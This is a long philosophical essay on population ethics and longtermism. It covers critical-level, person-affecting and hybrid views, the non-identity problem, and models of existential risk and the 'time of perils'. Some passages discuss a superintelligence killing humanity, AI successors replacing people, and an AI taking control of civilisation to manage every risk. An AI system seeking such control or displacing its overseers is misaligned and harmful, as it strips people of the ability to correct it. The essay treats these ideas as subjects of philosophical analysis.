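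Critical-level views favour five billion people living 200 years each over ten billion living 100 years each, because they subtract the critical level, c, once per person, and so subtract twice as much for the larger population. Arrhenius thinks this gives the popular answer for the wrong reason. The subtraction would favour the longer lives even if nobody existed in both futures, so that no one lost by being replaced. It would also favour 200 years of agony for five billion people over 100 years of agony for ten billion.

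He then imagines a couple who can either give their existing child 80 very good years, or have a second child who gets 80 while the first gets only 41. Most people would protect the first child. On a critical-level view, that choice is better only if the critical level, c, is higher than the value of a life of 41 very good years. With c that high, adding enough people who each live 40 very good years would be worse than adding any given number of people in extreme suffering.

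On a more direct approach, which Arrhenius calls comparativism, an outcome is worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been, and nobody is worse off for never existing. This favours extending the lives of people who exist either way, but with enough new people it ranks outcomes the same way as the total view. Suppose ten people could have lives worth 10 each, or lives worth 1 each alongside 200 additional people whose lives are also worth 1. The first outcome is worth 100. The second contains 210 units of well-being, minus 90 for what the original ten lost, so it ranks higher at 120. The deduction could count for more, but then a trivial loss to one existing person can outweigh an enormous difference in how well future people live.

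### The argument that new lives should come first

On the total view, replacing people with new people is better than extending their lives only if the new people's years are better than the extra years would have been. The philosopher Peter Singer considered a pill that doubles lifespan in a society that must keep its population stable. Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* reports a calculation in which a billion people living 150 years at 4.5 units of happiness a year produce 675 billion units. Two billion people living 75 years at the same level would produce the same total. If their years were slightly happier, because they spent more of them young, rejecting the pill would be better on the total view. Russell Blackford's reply defends a pluralist morality, in which total happiness is not the only thing that matters.

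Lewis makes a stronger claim in *How much life does a man need*, that life extension is immoral even if the extra years are just as good. His argument also assumes prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. He applies this view to well-being over a whole life, regardless of which particular people exist. He argues that the universe can support only a finite amount of life, and that a year given to someone who has already had 80 good ones does less good than the same year used to start or fill out a new life. He concludes that life extension is wrong because it gives more of the limited supply to fewer people.

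For example, if the moral value of a life is the square root of the number of good years in it, one life of 700 years is worth about 26, and ten lives of 70 years are worth about 84 together. Lewis supports the result by imagining ten possible people who don't know which of them will exist. If they dislike risk at all, they would rather each have 70 years for certain than a one-in-ten chance of 700 and otherwise nothing.

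But by the same formula, 700 one-year lives are worth 700, which is better still. Lewis calls this objection "Logan's sprint", and replies that childhood is partly an investment in adult goods such as romantic love, raising children and appreciating art. A life too short to reach them wastes the investment. This seems right, but it means the argument can't rest on prioritarianism alone. It also depends on when living longer stops making a life richer. Someone who thinks a 300-year life could contain goods that no 80-year life can will put that point much later than Lewis, who thinks the best length is plausibly shorter than our natural lifespan.

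Priority for the worse off also may not extend to people who never exist. The fair-innings argument favors the young because they have had less life, but someone who never exists can't have had less than anyone else. Lewis admits that most of us would rather give a year of healthy life to a 20-year-old than create a baby who dies at one. He defends the claim that non-existence can be worse for a person than a good life, but only "shakily".

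The premise about scarcity is true, but it doesn't show that an extra year for someone today takes a year from anybody else. That depends on whether longer-lived people have fewer children, and on whether resources limit the population at the time. Another 1,400 years for everyone now alive would use 11.2 trillion life-years, enough for 160 billion lives of 70 years. Even if all of those lives were never lived as a result, they would be only 0.16% of the hundred trillion people expected in the cautious estimate. From the impersonal perspective, extending the lives of people now alive matters much less than whether there is a future at all.

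### AI systems as future generations

If new people can replace existing ones, the replacements may not need to be human. Greaves and MacAskill's case for longtermism already allows for this, since they use "human" for any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, including a different species or beings that aren't biological. They think conscious AI is plausible because the leading theories in the philosophy of mind don't tie consciousness to biology. On the total view, a world in which AI systems killed everyone and then led happy lives for a billion years could be better than one in which humans survived for a thousand years.

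A 2023 Salon essay critical of people who welcome a future in which AI succeeds humanity distinguishes "terminal" extinction, the end of *Homo sapiens*, from "final" extinction, which also leaves no successor. A superintelligence that killed everyone would certainly cause terminal extinction, but it would cause final extinction only if neither it nor anything it created counted as a successor. Google co-founder Larry Page has called digital life a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that the outcome is "almost certain to be good" if we leave digital minds free.

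The total view supports this optimism much less than it may seem to. An AI system that isn't conscious, and has no well-being of any other kind, adds nothing to the total however clever it is, and a population of suffering systems would reduce it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the successors would be as numerous and as happy as the humans they replaced, and that otherwise they would add nothing. The expected loss from extinction then falls from a hundred trillion future lives to ninety trillion, which is still over 11,000 times the number of people killed.

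The calculation changes if digital minds could vastly outnumber people. If they were as happy as humans and 10,000 times as numerous, even a 0.01% chance of creating them would offset the loss of the whole human future in expected value. But this assumes that humans who survive would never create digital minds themselves. If they could create the same minds later, after learning what makes such lives go well, then on the total view it would be better to keep humans alive and wait.

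Other people reject AI successors for reasons unrelated to whether those successors would be happy. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that what we mean by "humanity", and so what counts as its extinction, depends on what we value about humans. Mogensen describes two such positions. Some philosophers want to conserve valuable things that already exist, and they would probably count only beings whose minds and bodies resemble ours as part of humanity. This might include billions of computer emulations of human brains, each with a human psychology and a virtual body, but not a radically alien intelligence. Others care about which values govern the future. They could accept very strange descendants if we had good reason to endorse each change along the way, but we would not have good reason to endorse a violent takeover.

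The economist Robin Hanson has predicted an economy of emulated minds in which short-lived copies do most of the work, each existing for a few minutes or hours to finish one task. If each copy's life is just worth living, the total view could rate a world with a trillion of them very highly, because every life adds to the total. Mogensen observes that a critical-level view would probably treat that world as a moral catastrophe, since such a short life is unlikely to contain enough good to reach the critical level.

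## Views on which only benefits to particular people count

Many people doubt that adding a happy person to the world in itself makes it better. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, the fact that a couple's child would be happy gives them no moral reason to have one, although the child's happiness would matter as much as anyone's once the child existed. Broome stated the idea more precisely as the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good life in itself makes the world neither better nor worse, but he eventually rejected it.

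Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, describes a donor with $4,500 to donate. The Against Malaria Foundation would use it to save a child, who would live another 70 good years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative would use it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10<sup>−16</sup>). If survival means 10<sup>17</sup> future lives of 70 years each, the nuclear donation adds an expected 700 years of life, ten times as many as the malaria donation. A natural reply is that the child already exists and will die without help, while nearly all of the 700 years would go to people who might never exist.

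Most replies of this kind start from the person-affecting idea that an improvement must be better for someone. They add the disputed claim that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. If existing were better for someone, never existing would presumably be worse for them, and it is hard to see how anything could be worse for somebody who doesn't exist.

### Whose well-being counts

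People who share Narveson's thought disagree about who counts.

- **Only existing people count.** We ignore everyone who is not yet alive when we decide.
- **Only people who will exist whatever we do count.** This adds, for example, a child who will be born next year whichever option we choose.
- **The Asymmetry.** The misery of contingent people, who will exist only if we make a certain choice, counts against creating them, but their happiness doesn't count in favour.
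- **Wide views.** To compare two outcomes, we first pair each person with themselves, and then pair up the people left over, even though they are different individuals. Only the surplus people in the larger population count as extra.
- **Existence can benefit people.** Someone who accepts this can say that creating a happy person is better for that person. If they also add up benefits, they arrive at the total view, and can still claim that every improvement is better for somebody.

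Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, explains the appeal of the Asymmetry in terms of who could complain. If we create someone who has a bad life, that person is our victim, but there is no victim if we don't create someone who would have had a good life.

Thomas also separates "hard" views from "soft" ones. On a hard view, we may not make existing people worse off in order to create happy people, while on a soft view we may do so but never have to.

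### Preventing extinction and improving a future that will exist anyway

The next three cases assume that eight billion people are alive, each with a lifetime well-being of 80, and that acting for the sake of the future would lower each person's lifetime well-being by one point.

1. **Extinction.** If we do nothing, humanity dies out painlessly once everyone now alive has died of other causes. If we act, a hundred trillion more people live at 80.
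2. **A good future.** A hundred trillion people will live later in any case. If we do nothing they live at 20, and if we act, a hundred trillion different people live at 60 instead.
3. **A miserable future.** This is the same as the second case, except that if we do nothing the later people live at −20.

| View | Extinction | A good future | A miserable future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Act | Act | Act |
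| Only existing people count | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Only people who will exist whatever we do count | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Asymmetry, without pairing (narrow, hard) | Don't act | Don't act | Act |
| Asymmetry, with pairing (wide, hard) | Don't act | Act | Act |
| Existence can benefit people, and benefits add up | Act | Act | Act |

A soft version of the Asymmetry would permit living people to prevent extinction but not require them to. The first column also leaves out the deaths an AI catastrophe would cause. If a superintelligence killed everyone, all six views would count the loss to eight billion existing people.

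The two views that ignore contingent people altogether imply that it is wrong for people to give up one point each to prevent a hundred trillion miserable lives. Many people find this hard to accept and so prefer the Asymmetry. But hard versions of the Asymmetry also have a strange implication. Suppose everyone now alive will have a wonderful life regardless, and future generations with wonderful lives will exist only if you accept the small pain of scratching your finger. Thornley notes that if only well-being is at stake, a hard view requires you not to scratch it.

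### The non-identity problem

In both cases with a future population, acting changes who is born, so the people it helps are not the ones who would otherwise have lived. This matters a great deal, because if the same hundred trillion people were going to exist either way, the only view in the table that would still imply we should not act is the one that counts only existing people.

In Parfit's best-known example, a community can use up certain resources or conserve them. If it chooses Depletion, life is slightly better for two centuries than it would have been under Conservation, but much worse for many centuries after that. The choice also affects who is born, and eventually everyone alive under Depletion is someone who would never have been born under Conservation. The non-identity problem is that Depletion seems clearly wrong, yet it has harmed none of these later people if their lives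 are worth living.

Longtermists often reply to doubts about the value of creating people by saying that they also want to make the future better. The non-identity problem threatens that aim too, since on a narrow view even a policy that doubled well-being in the year 3000 would benefit nobody alive then.

Wide views avoid this result. Suppose we must create either Healthy, with a life worth 100, or Unhealthy, with a life worth 1. A narrow view permits either choice, while a wide view compares the two as if they were the same person and so requires us to create Healthy. This seems right, but it gives up part of the original motivation for counting only benefits to particular people, because creating Healthy isn't better *for* anyone than creating Unhealthy.

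William MacAskill has argued that neutrality commits people to the narrow verdict. Suppose ending fossil fuel subsidies leads to Bob being born in 2070 instead of Alice, and he is happier than she would have been. If not creating Alice is neutral and creating Bob is neutral, then doing both seems neutral too. Katie Steele, in Campbell and Torpman's collection, finds this misleading. Neutrality is a claim about adding people, and someone who accepts it can still rank populations of the same size by how well off their members are.

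Even if Conservation is better, it may not follow that we must choose it. Greaves and MacAskill connect the two claims with the principle that we ought to do what is best when enough value is at stake. Mogensen rejects this principle in *Staking Our Future*, using an example from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. We can free him now only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that will last another hour. Many people think we should free him however many viewers are watching, even though with enough viewers their total enjoyment would be worth more than his relief. Mogensen also argues that the non-identity problem gives us plausible grounds for accepting longtermism about which outcomes are best while denying it about what we ought to do.

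The example alone can't show this, since centuries of hardship are not a trivial harm like missing a football match. But Greaves and MacAskill accept that typical longtermist projects give each future person only a very small chance of a large benefit. Someone who treats such a chance as a trivial benefit could put benefits to the far future in the same category as watching the match.

### How the Asymmetry can lead back to the far future

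The Asymmetry removes the main longtermist reason for preventing extinction, but bad lives still count, whenever they occur. If 1% of the hundred trillion future people would be miserable, that is a trillion people, or 125 for everyone alive today. A policy that cut the share to 0.99% would prevent ten billion miserable lives, more than the number of people now living. Thomas concludes that a great many views support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives, even if this leaves the present generation somewhat worse off.

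Unlike standard longtermism, this form gives little weight to humanity's survival for its own sake and great weight to whether the people or other beings who exist later will suffer.

The view that only complaints matter can also lead to implausible conclusions. Suppose Adam has a life worth 10, and we can add Eve and Cain with equally good lives, but only if we also add Abel, whose life is worth −1. Abel would have a complaint if we added the three, and nobody would have one if we didn't, so the view implies that we shouldn't add them. By the same reasoning, we should welcome a painless extinction, since any long future will contain some bad lives.

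Thomas doesn't find this compelling. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. The good lives of Eve and Cain can't require us to create them, but they might justify us in doing so despite Abel. Thomas builds this into a complete theory of the wide, hard kind, which compares two outcomes by adding up three things:

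- the change in total well-being for the people who exist in both;
- the difference in total well-being between equal numbers of contingent people in each outcome;
- the well-being of the surplus people in the larger population, but only if it is negative overall.

When outcomes are uncertain, the theory uses expected numbers and expected totals. It therefore permits a future with a few bad lives among many good ones, and still requires us to improve a future that will exist anyway.

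### Whether adding a person can be neutral

The philosopher Kieran Setiya has argued that if neutrality is right, and extra lives don't make the world better, then the longtermists' mathematics is mistaken. Steele replies that this objection doesn't apply to threats such as a lasting tyranny enabled by superintelligence, which would affect how well people live rather than how many there are. She also thinks neutrality gives present people much less protection than its supporters expect, even when the number of people is at stake.

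Her argument starts from one of Broome's. The comparison is between three outcomes. Each number is one person's lifetime well-being, and a dash means that the person never exists.

- A = (2, 3, –)
- B = (2, 3, 4)
- C = (2, 3, 5)

If "neutral" means "equally good", then B and C are each as good as A, so B and C are equally good. But C is better for the third person and worse for nobody, so it must be better than B. Broome concludes that neutral outcomes must instead be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. A city break and a wilderness holiday might be incommensurable, since a little extra spending money on the city break need not settle the choice.

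This removes the contradiction but causes another problem, which Broome calls greediness.

- D = (3, 4, –)
- E = (3, 4, 1)
- F = (3, 3, 3)

Neutrality implies that E is not worse than D. F is better than E, since it has a higher total and is more equal, so F can't be worse than D. But the only changes from D to F are a loss to the second person and an addition that was supposed to be neutral, so the addition must have cancelled the loss.

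Steele shows that much larger losses can go uncounted in the same way. Suppose eight billion people each have a well-being of 80 and nobody comes after them. Adding a hundred trillion people with lives barely above zero is neutral. If everyone then moves to 1, the original people lose 79 points each, but average well-being rises because the added people are so numerous. If we rank populations of the same size by their average, this outcome can't be worse than the one with only the original people at 80. Neutrality doesn't require the present generation to make this sacrifice, but it provides no reason against it.

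Gains can disappear as well. In Parfit's comparison of peace with a nuclear war that kills everyone, suppose the eight billion people now alive would have lives worth 5 with war and 80 with peace, and that peace would be followed by a hundred trillion people at 80. In a third outcome, the eight billion still have 5, but a hundred trillion people at 90 somehow follow them. By neutrality, this outcome is no better than the war. But its average is higher than that of peace, so it is better than peace. Peace is therefore not better than a war that kills everyone, which is very hard to believe.

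A supporter of neutrality can respond by limiting it to lives below some modest level of well-being, as Wlodek Rabinowicz does. This reduces the problem, but it also makes the view more like the total view, because the best new lives then improve the world. Another response, which Melinda Roberts defends in the same collection, is that the comparison between two options can depend on what else is available. She holds that an outcome can be worse than another only if someone in it could have been better off in some achievable alternative. If C is achievable, the third person in B could have had 5 instead of 4, so B is worse than A, while A and C are equally good. If C isn't achievable, A and B are equally good. Neither case produces a contradiction.

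Roberts's reply keeps much of what attracted people to neutrality. But it also implies that a life worth 4 is harmless if the person could not have had a better one, and makes the world worse if the same person could have had a life worth 5. This is an odd claim about how good the world is, though it would be quite natural as a claim about what parents owe a child they choose to have.

### When one person becomes two

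Thornley objects that person-affecting views can't give a satisfactory account of cases in which one person splits into two. Suppose surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness would continue into both.

| Outcome | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
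| No split | 80 | – | – |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

If Lefty and Righty count as extra people, a hard view forbids Split A, because Anna's own life is worth 70 instead of 80. But Split A seems better for Anna. If only Lefty had survived the operation, Anna would have had everything that matters in staying alive, followed by a wonderful life. It is hard to see how Righty's survival could turn that into a loss for her.

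Counting each of them for half doesn't work either. Split C would then be worth 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than the 80 for no split. But Split B seems better for Anna than no split, since Lefty alone would make it better, and Split C seems better for her than Split B. So on this view we should refuse Split C, even though it seems better for Anna and is good for everyone else.

The remaining option is to treat Lefty and Righty as existing people whose well-being counts in full. But then splitting a happy population into an enormous number of people with lives barely worth living would be an improvement, a result much like the Repugnant Conclusion. The view can also require huge sacrifices. If humans reproduced by splitting every 70 years, and the future could contain 10<sup>17</sup> wonderful lives of that length, everyone now alive would be required to give up nearly everything good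 in their lives if doing so raised the chance of that future by about one in 12 million. (Thornley's figure is ten times higher, which seems to be a slip.) Thornley concludes that person-affecting views face the same problems as the total view, as well as some of their own.

The best reply is that a sacrifice is easier to justify when the people who make it are the ones who gain. Thornley admits that he has no further argument, only his sense that a tiny chance of a distant payoff is little comfort whoever receives it. His objection is strongest against people who hold a person-affecting view to avoid conclusions like Parfit's. It is weaker against those who hold it because they think every loss must be a loss to someone, since people do gain and lose in the splitting cases.

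### The cost of rejecting longtermism on moral grounds

Critics often suggest that longtermism depends on utilitarianism, and that anyone with a different moral view can dismiss it without examining the facts. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) tests this claim in a case that grants the critics three assumptions: we can help everyone now alive with certainty, any attempt to improve the far future has at most a one in a thousand chance of working, and success would change the identity of everyone who benefits. He then asks what someone must give up to deny that trying to improve the far future could ever be the better option, however much was at stake.

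In a simplified version without risk, Ruth is alive now and everyone else will live later. A great life is worth 100 and an okay life is worth 50.

| Outcome | Ruth | Sam | Tess | Uma | Vic | Wes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better present | 100 | 50 | 50 | – | – | – |
| Better future | 50 | – | – | 100 | 100 | – |
| Rearranged | 100 | 100 | 50 | – | – | – |
| Third option | – | 100 | – | 50 | – | 50 |

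"Rearranged" and "Better future" each contain one okay life and two great ones, so they are equally good if it doesn't matter who has which life. "Rearranged" is also better than "Better present", since the same people exist in both and Sam gains. Therefore, "Better future" is better than "Better present".

Critics of longtermism may answer that it does matter who has which life. But if they compare outcomes by looking only at people who exist in both, their ranking can be circular. "Better present" beats "Better future" because of Ruth, "Better future" beats "Third option" because of Uma, and "Third option" beats "Better present" because of Sam. Critics can avoid this by saying that some outcomes with equal numbers of people can't be compared, but that is also a drawback.

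The argument can bring risk back in by starting with a future that is certain and better than the best present. Each step reduces that future's probability very slightly and, in return, makes everyone in it vastly better off, which seems to be an improvement. After enough steps, the probability is one in a thousand. Anyone who denies that this unlikely future is still better than the best present must say that at some point no gain, however large, is worth a minute reduction in probability, or that a series of improvements can leave things no better than before.

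These results have two limits. First, they show which outcomes are better, but not what we ought to do. Thomas thinks the Asymmetry strongly suggests that our obligations can be circular, so that we ought to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. He proposes borrowing methods from voting theory, where majority preferences can also be circular. A critic who follows Mogensen can also accept Wilkinson's ranking but deny that we have a duty to act on it. Second, the results don't directly address extinction. Wilkinson extends them to futures that are larger as well as better, in most cases by also assuming that an extremely happy extra person doesn't make things worse. But he always compares these futures with another future that has people in it, so his results support improving the future more directly than they support preventing extinction.

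### Giving existing people extra weight

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell rejects both the total view and the claim that happy new lives count for nothing. He argues that having another child is no substitute for saving a child you see drowning. But if new lives had no value, it would be fine for everyone now alive to be sterilised and use up the planet's resources if this made them slightly happier, even if a utopia would otherwise have followed. He proposes a hybrid view, on which we have strong reasons to help existing people and weaker reasons to create good lives.

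One worry is that if new lives have any value, people might have a duty to have children. Chappell answers that we don't think anyone has to donate a spare kidney, even though it could save someone's life. Rights over our own bodies explain this without denying that kidney patients' lives have value, and these rights apply even more strongly to pregnancy.

The hybrid view doesn't specify how much less a new life should count. Another problem is that people born in 2100 will by then be existing people with a claim to the extra weight, and may judge our choices differently than we do. But for extinction, the exact weight often makes no difference. If a new life counts for a hundredth as much as an existing one, the hundred trillion future people count as a trillion, which is still 125 for each person alive today. If some other disaster would end humanity within ten centuries anyway, there would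 be only about 12 future people for each person alive today, together counting for about an eighth of one existing person. On this view, the length of the future that AI puts at risk can determine whether present or future people matter more, and so how long a delay would be worthwhile.

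## How long civilisation will last and whether distant lives count less

The estimate of a hundred trillion future people assumed a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving for a billion years. Greaves and MacAskill reach the same number from the lifespans of other species. Mammal species last between half a million and six million years on average, so they use a million years, or ten thousand centuries, as a benchmark for humanity. At ten billion people a century, that gives a hundred trillion people.

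Other benchmarks give very different estimates. *Homo sapiens* has survived for over 200,000 years, which suggests it will last at least another 87,000 if natural causes are the only threat. Mass extinctions occur once every 30 to 100 million years. The United Nations projects that world population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Technology might later support a trillion people, but richer societies tend to have fewer children, so the population could also shrink.

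Much larger numbers of future people would require us to settle space or create digital minds. The solar system would give us over two billion times as much solar power as we have now, and the Milky Way has more than 250 million rocky planets that might be habitable. Digital minds would count towards the total if they matter morally, and they could cross interstellar space more easily than we can. Bostrom argued in 2003 that they could turn energy into conscious life more efficiently, and that on the total view we should maximise the chance of eventually settling space.

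Greaves and MacAskill take these scenarios from work by Newberry:

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Solar system | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
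| Solar system, with digital minds | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Milky Way | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>34</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> |

The expected number of future lives depends almost entirely on the largest scenario that we take at all seriously. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10<sup>32</sup> expected lives, while a 50% chance of having no future at all only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10<sup>24</sup>. They repeat their calculations with 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> for readers who don't want the argument to depend on tiny chances of enormous populations. The next table gives the expected number of lives that $100 would save or make possible.

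| Use of $100 | 10<sup>14</sup> future lives | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimalarial bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

If humanity stays on Earth, only AI safety does better than bednets, though on the weakest evidence.

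### The effect of a constant risk

Unlike other mammals, humans build nuclear weapons and engineer viruses. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten thousand from natural causes and one in six from all causes. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad shows that if the risk stays this high, the expected value of the future is much lower.

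His simplest model, which he credits to Ord, assumes that each century of human existence is worth v, that the risk of extinction is r in every century, and that nothing of value follows extinction. We survive this century with probability 1 − r, the next one as well with probability (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

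Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. So the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

The risk cancels out. When r is high there is more danger to remove, but there is also less future to save.

| | r = 20% | r = 0.1% |
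|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | 4v | 999v |
| Expected future people, at ten billion a century | 40 billion | About 10 trillion |
| Value of surviving this century | 5v | 1,000v |
| Rise in the chance of survival if we halve this century's risk | 10 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Gain from halving it | 0.5v | 0.5v |

Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value (v). A reduction of a given absolute size is worth less when the background risk (r) is higher. Lowering this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth 0.1v when r is 0.1%, but only 0.0005v when r is 20%.

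Many longtermists believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad concludes that the first belief undermines the second. If ten billion people live in each century, the risk would have to stay as low as 0.01% per century for us to expect a hundred trillion future people. That is Ord's figure for the risk from natural causes alone.

In the earlier example, a billion pounds lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point. With a constant 20% risk from all causes, this saves about 500,000 lives in expectation instead of a billion. That is five lives per £10,000, hardly more than the four that the best short-term charities would save. But if the total risk is that high, AI is probably responsible for much more than 0.1%. If it accounts for half of the 20%, and a billion pounds would still avert one AI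 catastrophe in a hundred, the spending removes 0.5% of this century's risk and saves 50 million lives in expectation, or 500 per £10,000. So Thorstad's result limits how valuable safety work can be, but it doesn't show that the work is a poor use of money. He accepts that it could still be quite valuable.

If later centuries will be worth more than this one, the ceiling rises, but much less when risk is high. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v at a constant risk of 20% and 50v at 0.2%. If value grows with the cube of that number, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction at a fixed speed, the cut is worth about 60v at 20% and 75 million v at 0.2%. Lowering the risk in every future century doesn't help much either, since at 20% a 10% cut in all of them is worth only five-ninths of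 v. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model with more complicated patterns of risk and growth to examine when reducing existential risk should be a global priority.

### The time of perils

Longtermists' most promising reply is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through this period, the risk falls and stays low.

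In Thorstad's version, the risk is r for N centuries and s in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + fr(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × v(1 − s)/s

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and is at most v. The second term is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of being there. The table shows what a 10% cut is worth when r is 20%.

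| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

With a constant 20% risk, the same cut is worth 0.1v. The reply can therefore restore a very large value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Someone who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend, but would have a long and happy life afterwards, should try very hard to survive the weekend. If the danger lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

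Being unsure how high a constant risk is doesn't have the same effect. If risks of 20% and 0.01% per century are equally likely, the expected future is about 5,000 centuries long. But a 10% cut in this century's risk is still worth only 0.1v, because that is its value in either case. For the cut to be worth much more, the risk has to be high now and low later.

Thorstad considers three reasons why it might fall:

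- **Growing wisdom.** Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient and united. But uniting the world would make a country with 5% of its population consider at most 20 times as many people, and voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.
- **Growing wealth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most of the risk that worries longtermists comes from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.
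- **Settling space.** An asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But natural disasters are a tiny part of Ord's one in six, and a superintelligence that had conquered the Earth could probably reach Mars. Colonies around other stars would be safer, but we won't have them for many millennia.

Thorstad leaves aside a fourth possibility, that advanced AI ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every major risk. This fits the model's two conditions better than the other three do. Superintelligence might arrive soon, so the dangerous period could be short. It might be able to detect engineered viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, and because it is software, it could keep doing so for a very long time. Much of the danger from AI would come when it is launched, so that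 danger wouldn't recur every century.

This is why the time of perils reply often depends on safe advanced AI. This strengthens the case for AI safety, because a successful launch would then protect humanity from other dangers too. But the system would have to remain safe for thousands of centuries, and one powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also keep a bad regime in place forever.

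Still, longtermists don't have to show that the time of perils hypothesis is true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that two dangerous centuries will be followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v in expectation, 160 times as much as if the risk stayed at 20%. The value stays low only if the hypothesis is very unlikely, and Thorstad's objections to three arguments for it don't show that it is.

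### Whether the effects of smaller catastrophes also last

Parfit claimed that extinction would be far worse than a war that killed 99% of people, but his claim depended on the survivors recovering. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) test this in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, using standard models of how many children people have. They accept for the sake of argument that every extra good life makes the world better, no matter when someone lives it.

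Disasters can be compared by their "long-term value ratio", the percentage of all present and future lives a disaster would take divided by the percentage of present lives it would take. For extinction, the ratio is 100% divided by 100%, or 1. A plague that killed 10% of people would have a ratio near zero if the population soon recovered, or 1 if every later generation were 10% smaller.

Using the ratio to guide spending assumes that governments care only about people now alive and spend their money well. The last pound spent on each danger then does equal good for those people, so someone who also cares about future people should put extra money wherever the ratio is highest. Preventing extinction is the best choice only if other disasters have ratios below 1.

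Suppose half the world's people die but their land, buildings and machines survive. Each model gives a different prediction.

| Model | What determines how many children people have | What happens to the population |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | The family size people regard as ideal | It stays half as large as it would have been |
| Barro–Becker | Parents' wealth, and the wages they give up to raise children | It may partly recover or fall further behind |
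| Malthusian | The supply of natural resources | It grows back to the limit |

In the Barro–Becker model, a disaster's effect on later population is unclear because survivors would earn higher wages, as ordinary Europeans did after the Black Death. They could afford more children, but they would lose more pay for each hour spent on a child. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%, while larger losses grow over time. The ratio of later to initial population loss peaks at just under 2.4, for a disaster that kills about 35% of people. Alexandrie and Eden take this only as evidence that some disasters could have ratios above 1.

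In a summary of the work, Alexandrie contrasts this with an "all-factor shock", which destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion. The population then does not recover in any of the models, because the survivors are no richer than before and have no reason to have more children. If a war destroyed 99% of people, capital and natural resources, later generations would be 1% of the size they would otherwise have been. The loss from that war, compared with peace, would be 99 times as large as the further loss from extinction, which reverses Parfit's ranking.

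The same reasoning applies to saving lives. If we save one of the eight billion people now alive and add enough capital to keep the amount per person constant, every later generation is larger by one part in eight billion. If we expect a hundred trillion future people, that makes 12,500 additional lives. Extinction would lose the same number of future lives for each person killed. So if resources don't limit the population, preventing extinction does not differ in kind from saving people today.

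Alexandrie and Eden estimate that saving a life in this way costs about $45,000, of which $5,000 pays for bednets and the rest is capital. With 10<sup>24</sup> expected future lives, $100 adds about 275 billion lives. That is over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for preventing pandemics, but only about a quarter of their estimate of one trillion for AI safety. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the 275 billion figure literally, since it assumes that the same economic model will hold indefinitely.

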